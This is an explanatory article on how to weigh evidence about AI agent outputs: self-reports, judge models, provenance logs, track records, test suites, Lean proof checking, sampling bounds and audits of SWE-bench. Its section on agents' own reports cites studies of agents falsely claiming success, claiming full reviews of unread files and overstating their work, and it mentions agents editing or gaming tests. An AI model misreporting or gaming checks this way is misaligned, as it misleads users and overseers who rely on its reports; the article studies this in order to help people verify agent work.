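# Trusting AI agent outputs: answer keys, other models' opinions, provenance records and track records

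## What it means to trust an agent's output

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or browsing the web, with limited supervision. Definitions differ between fields. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools, to reach a particular goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues only products with four properties: autonomy, complex goals, interaction with an environment, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. In practice, this meant having write access to a computer and making at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance.

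When an agent finishes, it returns an answer, a report or a changed file, and someone must decide whether to rely on it. Trust here means that decision. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes trust as one party choosing to rely on another under uncertainty and risk.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a software bug. The agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the program's code) and reports that the bug is fixed. To decide whether to accept the patch, the user has the agent's report, a test suite, a review of the patch by another model, a signed log of the agent's work, and a history of 50 earlier patches from the same agent, 35 of which were correct.

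The ground truth is whether the patch is correct, regardless of what any model says, and the user usually cannot see it directly. The test suite is an answer key, which is a usable substitute for ground truth that does not depend on the agent. A known answer, a proof checker or a later real-world outcome can play the same role. The other model's review is a peer opinion, and a model in that position is a judge. Several models whose verdicts or answers are counted together form a panel. The signed log is a provenance record, which covers the sources, tools, model and steps behind the output. The history is a track record. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, recommends checking what an output does wherever the task allows it, as it does for code. For an essay, where nobody has defined "good" precisely, a model's opinion may be the only automatic check available.

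The track record concerns the agent, while the other three kinds of evidence concern this patch. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the same distinction for machine-learning classifiers, between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A good score is not enough to justify either kind of trust. One of the paper's text classifiers, built to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but it relied partly on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

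### The odds rule

A check is useful to the extent that it treats correct and incorrect outputs differently. Two numbers describe this. The true-pass rate $t$ is the share of correct outputs that the check approves, and the false-pass rate $f$ is the share of incorrect outputs that it approves. If $C$ stands for "the output is correct" and $W$ for "the output is wrong", then after a pass

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{pass})}{P(W \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(W)} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

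The odds after a pass equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the true-pass rate divided by the false-pass rate. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule.

The agent's track record of 35 correct patches out of 50 gives a prior of 70% that the patch is correct, or odds of 7 to 3. Suppose the test suite passes 98% of correct patches (its true-pass rate) and 2% of incorrect ones (its false-pass rate). A pass then multiplies the odds by 49, to about 114 to 1, which raises confidence to about 99%. At these rates, 1,000 patches from this agent would include 700 correct ones and 300 incorrect ones. The suite would pass 686 of the correct patches and 6 of the incorrect ones, so 686 of the 692 passing patches would be correct.

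A failed test uses the complements of the two rates, 2% over 98%, and brings the 70% down to between 4% and 5%.

How much a user can trust a patch that passes depends mostly on the false-pass rate, the share of incorrect patches that the test suite approves. A strict suite that rejects one in five correct patches but approves only 2% of incorrect ones would leave the user almost 99% confident that a passing patch is correct. A lax suite that approves 98% of correct patches and half of incorrect ones would leave the user 82% confident. Knowing that a check approves nearly all good work is therefore of little use without also knowing how much bad work it approves.

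The rule also shows that trust in an agent can differ from trust in its output. If an agent that is right 95% of the time submits a patch that fails the good suite, that patch has about a 28% chance of being correct, while the mediocre agent's patch, which passed, has a 99% chance.

The rule does not specify how much confidence is enough. V and colleagues compare a patch that a developer reads before accepting with an identical patch that an agent commits with no review. Without review, nobody will notice a subtle error until the program fails in use, so the severity of a failure and the agent's consistency matter more, and the user should ask for different evidence about the same code.

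### Why the agent's own report counts for little

The note that came with the patch is a kind of check, in which the agent approves its own work. Its value as evidence depends on how often agents report success when they have failed.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured this on two benchmarks where a program grades the final state of a simulated environment. In customer-service tasks, 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action, such as a refund, that had not happened. In the other benchmark, AppWorld, agents do tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, then write "success" or "fail" into a database field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished. Their rate of reporting success was therefore 100% for both successful and failed runs, so the ratio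 is 1 and the report gives the user no evidence that the task succeeded. The other two designs sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that ended with a status. Even if these agents never under-reported a real success, the ratio could be no higher than 1.3, which would raise a 70% prior to about 75%. The AppWorld runs used GPT-4o and other models of its period, so the exact figure may not apply to current agents.

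Newer models still show this pattern. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% explicitly claimed a full review and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. The researchers made the five scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general.

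Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A report can misstate a detail about a good patch, so this is not a false-pass rate. But in a separate set of 339 claims, where a user had objected and the agent had then conceded the point, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent did merge its changes, pass 225 tests and push the result before reporting "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request the user cared about had not changed.

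A user could ask the agent for a probability instead of a yes. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested something close to this on 100 programming tasks, giving each finished patch to a fresh agent built on the same model. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. With Gemini 3 Pro it was 77% against 22%, and with Claude Opus 4.5 it was 61% against 27%. Subtracting a fixed amount could correct the overconfidence, but it wouldn't help a user tell correct patches from incorrect ones, because both received nearly the same estimates. Given one of each, the GPT reviewer would rate the correct patch higher about 58% of the time and the Gemini reviewer about 51%, while chance would give 50%. Telling the GPT reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by about the same amount for correct and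 incorrect patches, so they were no more informative.

The reason agents do this is less certain. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, because a grader who sees only a convincing summary cannot tell whether the work was done, but they did not test this explanation. Letting the user check the result independently may help. In Advani's data, the simulated customer could check the state of the system in a third customer-service domain, telecom, and only 3% of failures there came with a false report of success. However, this is a single domain, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

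### When two checks may be multiplied

Applying the odds rule once for each check assumes that the checks err independently. Suppose two reviewing models each approve 90% of correct patches and 30% of incorrect ones, a ratio of 3. If the odds that a patch is correct start at 7 to 3, one approval raises them to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Under the independence assumption, a second approval raises them to 21 to 1, or about 95%.

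The second multiplication is legitimate only if the two reviews are conditionally independent. Two checks are conditionally independent if, once one knows whether the output is correct, one verdict says nothing more about the other. What the rule strictly requires as the second factor is

$$\frac{P(B \text{ passes} \mid A \text{ passed}, C)}{P(B \text{ passes} \mid A \text{ passed}, W)},$$

that is, how reviewer $B$ treats the patches that reviewer $A$ has already let through. Under conditional independence this is just $B$'s ordinary ratio, 90 over 30. Now suppose that the bad patches that get past $A$ tend to be the ones that get past $B$ as well, so that $B$ approves 60% of them and still approves 90% of the good ones. The factor drops to 1.5 and the user ends at 91%. If $B$ merely copies $A$, the factor is 1 and the user stays at 87.5%, however many copies they consult.

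Conditional independence differs from plain independence. Two competent reviewers will often agree because both are responding to the same patch, and this is a concern only when the patch is wrong.

That can happen in many ways. Both reviewers may read the same misleading code comment or the same ambiguous bug description. A reviewer who sees that the tests passed may approve for that reason, in which case the review largely repeats the test result. Two products may share an underlying model, since nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Different models can also make the same mistake. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three of them to forecast success before any code existed, the three agreed on 87% of tasks but were right in only 13% of those agreements. A user can make a similar mistake alone by using the track record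 to set a prior of 70% and then counting it again as a reason to believe the patch.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applied the same algebra to human opinion. In his extreme case, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so even a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Someone who adopts an expert's view only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds nothing if they are just as likely to adopt it when it is false as when it is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second opinion deserves weight when its holder would have had some chance of catching an error, either by reaching the view from separate evidence or by examining the expert's reasons and looking for what might defeat them. A model has that chance if it runs the agent's patch on fresh inputs, but mostly lacks it if it reads only the agent's summary.

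### Goldman's novice and the experts

Goldman's wider question is how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinion in the field worth relying on, and no time to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks there is often something to go on, and he lists five sources of evidence:

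1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from additional experts;
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", including the credentials that experts have earned;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

He says that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence", but he does not otherwise rank the list or present it as exhaustive.

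Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who cannot judge most of the premises. The novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise, but adds that quick, smooth answers may only be polish. The sign is probably even weaker for agents. On one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a model estimated the chance of success at 45% before any patch existed and at 82% after reading a plausible-looking patch that turned out to fail.

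Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since certifiers pass trainees who share their methods and core beliefs. Credentials therefore raise the same problem as the guru. Counting experts does too, because a small group of reliable experts who think separately can outweigh a larger group who do not. To show how interests can bias experts, he cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An agent isn't paid, but if its training favoured reports of success, as Smyth and colleagues suspect, the user has a similar reason to discount such reports.

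Novices who cannot judge answers in a field can still check an expert's track record, Goldman argues, because a question can be beyond them at one time and within their reach at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outdoors there that day will know. Similarly, a person who has no idea how to fix an air conditioner can tell whether it is running again. With many bugs, a user who could never have written the patch can see whether the crash has stopped, and that later outcome serves as an answer key.

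Provenance is not one of the five sources, but Goldman comes close to it in a comparison with eyewitnesses. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether the witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. A signed log similarly lets the user find out how an agent did its work, for instance whether it ran the tests that its note mentions.

Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. Once novices have verified a few experts by their results, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for, and counting opinions starts to make sense. But novices seldom have those results. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right. The user with 50 earlier patches is better placed than the juror, but only if somebody checked which of the 50 worked.

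## Checking an output against an answer key

To find out whether the new patch or any of the agent's 50 earlier ones works, someone has to check it against something other than the agent's claim that it does. An answer key can take several forms, and what a pass shows depends on the form.

### Forms of check

The simplest answer key is a known answer. A program extracts the agent's final answer, converts it to a standard form (so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal) and compares it with the stored one. If the stored answer is right, a pass shows that the agent's answer is also right, but not that its reasoning was, which matters for predicting how the agent will do on the next question. An agent that guesses will pass a quarter of the time when there are four options, and about one time in a thousand when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

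Matching also requires a task with a single right answer, but most bugs have many correct fixes. A user who accepted only patches that matched a human developer's fix line by line would reject nearly every good patch.

Tests check a software patch by its behaviour. A program applies the patch to a clean copy of the software, runs it on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For a bug fix, some tests should reproduce the bug, failing before the patch and passing after it. Others should cover what already worked and pass both times. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a larger case. RealWorld is a reference design for a blogging site, with two official test suites. One sends requests to the server and checks the data that comes back, and the other clicks through the site in a real browser. A developer could therefore write the whole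 site in Lean, a language better known for checking mathematical proofs, and still use the official tests.

Passing a test suite shows that the program gave the expected results on the inputs tested. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs, and a suite might cover a few hundred, so a wrong patch can still pass.

Some agents take actions, such as issuing a refund or moving a meeting, rather than produce an answer or code, so the checker has to inspect the resulting state. A program can compare the final database with what the task called for, as in Advani's benchmarks. It should also look for changes the task did not call for, or it would pass an agent that refunded the right customer but also cancelled a stranger's order. A pass covers only what the program inspected, at the time it inspected it. The agent in Yang and colleagues' study pushed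 its work to the wrong repository, and checking the pull request would have revealed the failure.

A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. A proof that passes establishes the statement for every case it covers, including those nobody tried. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a lecture by the creator of the Lean language, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a C library for compressing data, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and then the AI proved it correct for every possible input.

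The user can also install the patch and wait to see whether the crash comes back. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the crash occurred before. Suppose it occurred in 1% of sessions. If the patch does not work, the chance of 300 sessions without a crash is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So 300 crash-free sessions are a check with a false-pass rate of about 5%, and they raise the 70% prior to about 98%. Thirty crash-free sessions would raise it only to about 76%, because a useless patch would pass this shorter check about three times in four. The drawback is that the user has to run the patch, at least on trial, to get this evidence.

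### What makes a key independent

Whether an answer key is independent of the agent depends on who wrote it, when they finalized it, and whether the agent could see or change it.

Suppose someone reports a bug in which invoices dated the 31st appear under the wrong month. The agent wrongly concludes that they belong to the following month, changes the code, and writes a test that expects the following month. The test passes, but it would pass for any patch based on the same misreading. Its false-pass rate for that kind of error is close to 100%, so it gives the user almost no evidence that the patch is correct. A test that a developer wrote from the billing rules before the agent started would have failed. If another model from the same family writes the test, the result is harder to predict, because that model may misread the report in the same way.

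Setting the answer key early does not help if the agent can change it later. An agent with write access to the test folder can edit or delete a failing test, so the user should run the tests from a copy the agent never touched.

The harm from letting an agent see the answer key depends on how much of the task the key covers. A test suite covers a few inputs, and an agent that has read it can write code that returns the expected values for those inputs and nothing useful for the rest. A formal statement covers the whole claim, so the only legitimate way to pass is to prove it. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, which ranks systems on translating hard mathematics into checkable form, even favors problems with a publicly available solution in ordinary mathematical language. Comparator, a program that checks submitted Lean proofs, verifies each entry, so an agent that borrows ideas from the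 public solution must still turn them into a valid formal proof.

A correct answer that an agent remembers from its training data is still useful to someone who only wants that one question answered, but it can mislead anyone who uses it to predict how the agent will do on new questions. For this reason, Reservoir's *LiveLeanTriathlon*, a set of theorems for testing automatic provers, was published with the proofs removed. Li, at Oxford, renamed the terms in the Natural Number Game, a series of beginners' exercises in Lean, so that models could not match them against remembered text. Every model took longer to respond, which suggests that they had been getting some help from the familiar names.

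### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians build on far more results than any of them could check personally, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". One response is to use proof assistants, which are programs for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and its main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified.

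The author first writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones, and then supplies a proof. Lean treats the statement as a data type and the proof as an object of that type. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A proof is in effect a small program. Given a number $m$ with $a = 2m$ and a number $k$ with $b = 2k$, it returns the number $m + k$, together with a derivation of

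$$a + b = 2(m + k).$$

If the author made a sign error and returned $m - k$, no derivation of $a + b = 2(m - k)$ would exist, and Lean would report an error.

The kernel performs this check. Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same check whether a proof came from a professor or a language model. Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026) explains that once the statement is correct, only the existence of the proof matters to the reader, not its contents.

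The reader still has to check the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, lists four questions to ask before relying on Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper, since a misstated theorem is still valid code. The second is whether the code compiles on the reader's machine.

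A proof can also rest on assumptions that its author added. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, but an author can declare another, and the kernel will accept it without proof. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, would allow an axiom that stands in for an important earlier result too hard to verify in Lean, but estimates that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Simple filters catch the crudest problems. When Hatfield (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash on 297 problems, one solution passed the checking program. The program listed the axioms behind each proof and rejected any code containing one of 19 banned words, including "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof.

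In reply to Hatfield, the mathematician Johan Commelin recommended Comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, the user puts the statement in a "challenge" file and the agent's work in a "solution" file, then lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. Comparator confirms that the solution proves the theorem in the challenge file, using only those axioms. The user can also have a second kernel repeat the check.

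This separation matters most for very long proofs. In 2026, Anthropic had Claude write a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, so the agents that wrote the proof did not also decide what counted as the theorem. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but its answer key is less independent because the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

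The kernel itself can contain bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and the Lean team published two accounts of such bugs in August 2026. Lean now ships with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved it consistent. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still let a false proof through, so the team also translated it into Rust, which has its own compiler. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both compilers, so the two kernels are close to conditionally independent with respect to compiler bugs, and a pass from both is considerably stronger evidence than a pass from one.

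### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

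About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, as Xena notes. These numbers alone are very weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the others. A single error placed at random would have fallen in a manuscript without Lean code about 55% of the time, and three unrelated errors would all have done so about one time in six.

The way Lean works is a much better reason for confidence. A proof with a wrong sign fails because the next step does not follow, as in the faulty proof about even numbers. If the kernel is sound, a proof with this kind of error cannot compile.

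This protection covers only what the Lean code states. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal proofs were unfinished. One paper contains the model's claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself. Readers can rely on the kernel for the corollary, but they have only the written argument for the conjecture, as with a paper that has no Lean code.

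### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The same method works for programs, which makes it more relevant to the user's patch. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs.

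The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, so the researchers turned each test into a statement that the program will exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library.

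The fuzz tests already existed, so Claude did not choose what it had to prove. The work also turned up errors, because an attempt to prove that a program never crashes will fail if the program can crash. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the libexpat library, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

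The guarantee covers only the 239 entry points, and only programs that run as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, whereas most laptops and phones use other kinds. It also assumes a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux, so the proof may not apply if the real system behaves differently. Where Claude repaired a library first, the proof covers the repaired version and doesn't protect users who still run the old one.

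The property is also narrow. An image library that decoded every picture upside down would satisfy it as long as the program did not crash or fail an assertion. A proof of this kind about the patched program could come close to establishing that the patch fixes a user's crash, but it is no evidence that the patch fixes a bug that puts a wrong total on an invoice.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives a concrete example. Fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, supporting software that the program needs to run but that the proof did not cover.

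### What a sample shows about the rest

Nobody can check everything an agent produces this thoroughly, but a random sample can put a limit on how often it is wrong. Suppose the agent's true error rate is $p$, and someone checks $n$ of its outputs at random. The chance that all of them are correct is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

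$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, $p$, is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of 300 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this bound as $3/n$.

| Random checks, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
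| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound hardly depends on how many outputs the agent has produced in total, so 300 checks are about as informative for a million patches as for ten thousand. Very low error rates are hard to establish because lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many clean checks. A sample that contains a few errors still gives a useful bound. One error in 300 raises it to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. The agent in the example had 15 bad patches out of 50, so the best estimate of its error rate is 30%, but the rate could plausibly be as high as 42%.

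The calculation assumes that the check catches every error and that the sample is random. If a test suite approves half of all incorrect patches, 300 passes in a row would only show that the error rate is below about 2%. The manuscripts that came with Lean code were not a random sample of the 722, since they were the ones for which somebody had a formal proof ready. Finding no errors among them would put no limit on the error rate of the others. The same arithmetic applies to spot checks of a judge's verdicts.

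The bound applies to future work only if the future tasks resemble the sampled ones. Suppose 285 of the 300 patches fixed simple display bugs and 15 fixed concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. A clean result bounds the overall error rate at 1%, but only 15 of the clean checks were on concurrency bugs, so the bound for those is 18%. If the user then gives the agent only concurrency bugs, the 18% bound applies. An update to the underlying model creates a similar problem, because the sample came from the agent as it was before the update.

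### When checking is cheaper than producing

Checking an answer can take far less work than producing it, because producing it often requires a search that checking does not. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and generated about six billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), including failed attempts. Lean's kernel only had to check the finished proof.

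Checking 13 million lines still takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. More typical jobs need much less computing power. The con-leche kernel can recheck all of Mathlib, which is less than a fifth as long as the Fermat proof, in about 100 seconds.

Human readers have never been able to check a proof this easily. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians spent two months examining it before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year to repair it. According to Anthropic, a prize announced in 1908 for proving the theorem drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year.

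To get these savings, somebody first has to put the work into a form that a machine can check. The engineers who verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program, according to Langley. This extra work kept formal proofs out of most software, but language models have now sharply reduced it.

Writing and reading the specification can also take a lot of work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification has become the bottleneck. Even for an ordinary patch, writing a test that reproduces a crash may take longer than fixing it if the crash occurs only on one customer's server under heavy load.

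Claims that something does not exist are also hard to check. A user can check a reported bug at line 212 by looking at that line, but checking a claim that the program has no other bugs may take as much work as the original review. Smyth and colleagues got around this by planting defects, which gave them an answer key. A user can do the same by adding a few known bugs to a copy of the program before asking for a review. If the agent finds them all, that suggests it searched well, at least for bugs of that kind.

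Other tasks have no practical answer key. A 20-year forecast is easy to check, but only after 20 years. For an essay or a business plan, the user can check individual quotations and figures, but these checks don't show whether the essay or plan as a whole is good.

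## How answer keys go wrong

The test suite in the running example passes 98% of correct patches and 2% of incorrect ones. Real answer keys often do much worse, but a pass from a bad key looks the same as a pass from a good one. Users cannot tell that a key is bad unless someone audits it, and researchers have now audited several kinds.

### Errors in expert labels

Where no program can check the answers, people who build benchmarks usually ask experts to label them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such labels are. The researchers had AI systems write long research reports, then asked PhD-level specialists to mark claims in them as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Each specialist worked in a field where they had published and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of these,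 the researchers had introduced an error into a real sentence from a report, such as reversing a cause and its effect, so they knew the answer in advance.

Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, since 120 of them contained planted errors. Even if the specialists wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they must have missed at least 33 planted errors. A key this inaccurate is weak evidence, because if its errors were equally common on true and false claims, agreement with it would multiply the odds by only about 1.6, raising a probability of 70% to 78%.

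Huang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed key with a procedure called audit-then-score. An AI fact-checker reviews the claims and, wherever it disagrees with the current label, must submit its own label with evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the recorded reasons for the existing label, and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The fact-checker is then scored against the revised key. With the specialists as auditors and a stronger fact-checker in each round, label accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

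In the first audit round, the specialists corrected 32 mistakes after seeing a correct verdict from the fact-checker, and changed four correct labels to wrong ones. They corrected none of the 16 mistakes that the fact-checker had also made, which suggests that the improvement came from the fact-checker's evidence rather than from a second look alone. Errors that both make therefore stay in the answer key.

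Wrong labels also make good checkers look worse than they are. The team's own fact-checker agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims. After the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they put its accuracy at 94.7%. That figure may be too high, because reviewing only the disagreements misses cases where the fact-checker agreed with a wrong label.

### Tests that pass bad patches

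SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass hidden tests from the project's developers. Most audits have examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had already screened for quality.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. A patch can therefore fix the reported bug, break something else and still pass. The paper audits 877 passing patches from three systems. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed. They also generated new inputs to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 260 patches behaved differently on at least one. In *Patch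 correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare the results of this audit with those of many others.

A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. When the auditors examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. A bug report may leave unclear what the program should do with an unusual input, and the developers' own fix may have unintended side effects.

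Later audits overturned a larger share of passing patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests for code that the original tests never ran, and for plausible but wrong patches that they let through. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or 20%. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gave all 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, whose patches passed the hidden tests on 425 of them, or 85.0%. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 32%, which left 58.2% of the tasks counted as solved.

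These numbers imply a false-pass rate far above 2%. Suppose the 134 overturned patches and the 75 that had failed the hidden tests were all wrong. The tests then passed 134 of 209 wrong patches, a false-pass rate of 64%, and a pass would raise the user's 70% only to 78%. But the audit used the developers' fix as its standard, so some of the 134 may be legitimate alternatives. If only a third of them were wrong, the false-pass rate would be about 37%, and a pass would raise the 70% to 86%.

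METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applied a stricter standard by asking whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Maintainers can also reject working code because it is hard to read, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many patches are wrong. Unlike human contributors, the agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to feedback.

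### Tests that reject good patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concerns the opposite error, where tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one implementation. For example, one test file imported a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One description mentioned only one bug, but the tests also checked for two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.

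OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks it represents are alone 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1% broken. Models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete fixes on some of these tasks, and models may have guessed unstated requirements on others.

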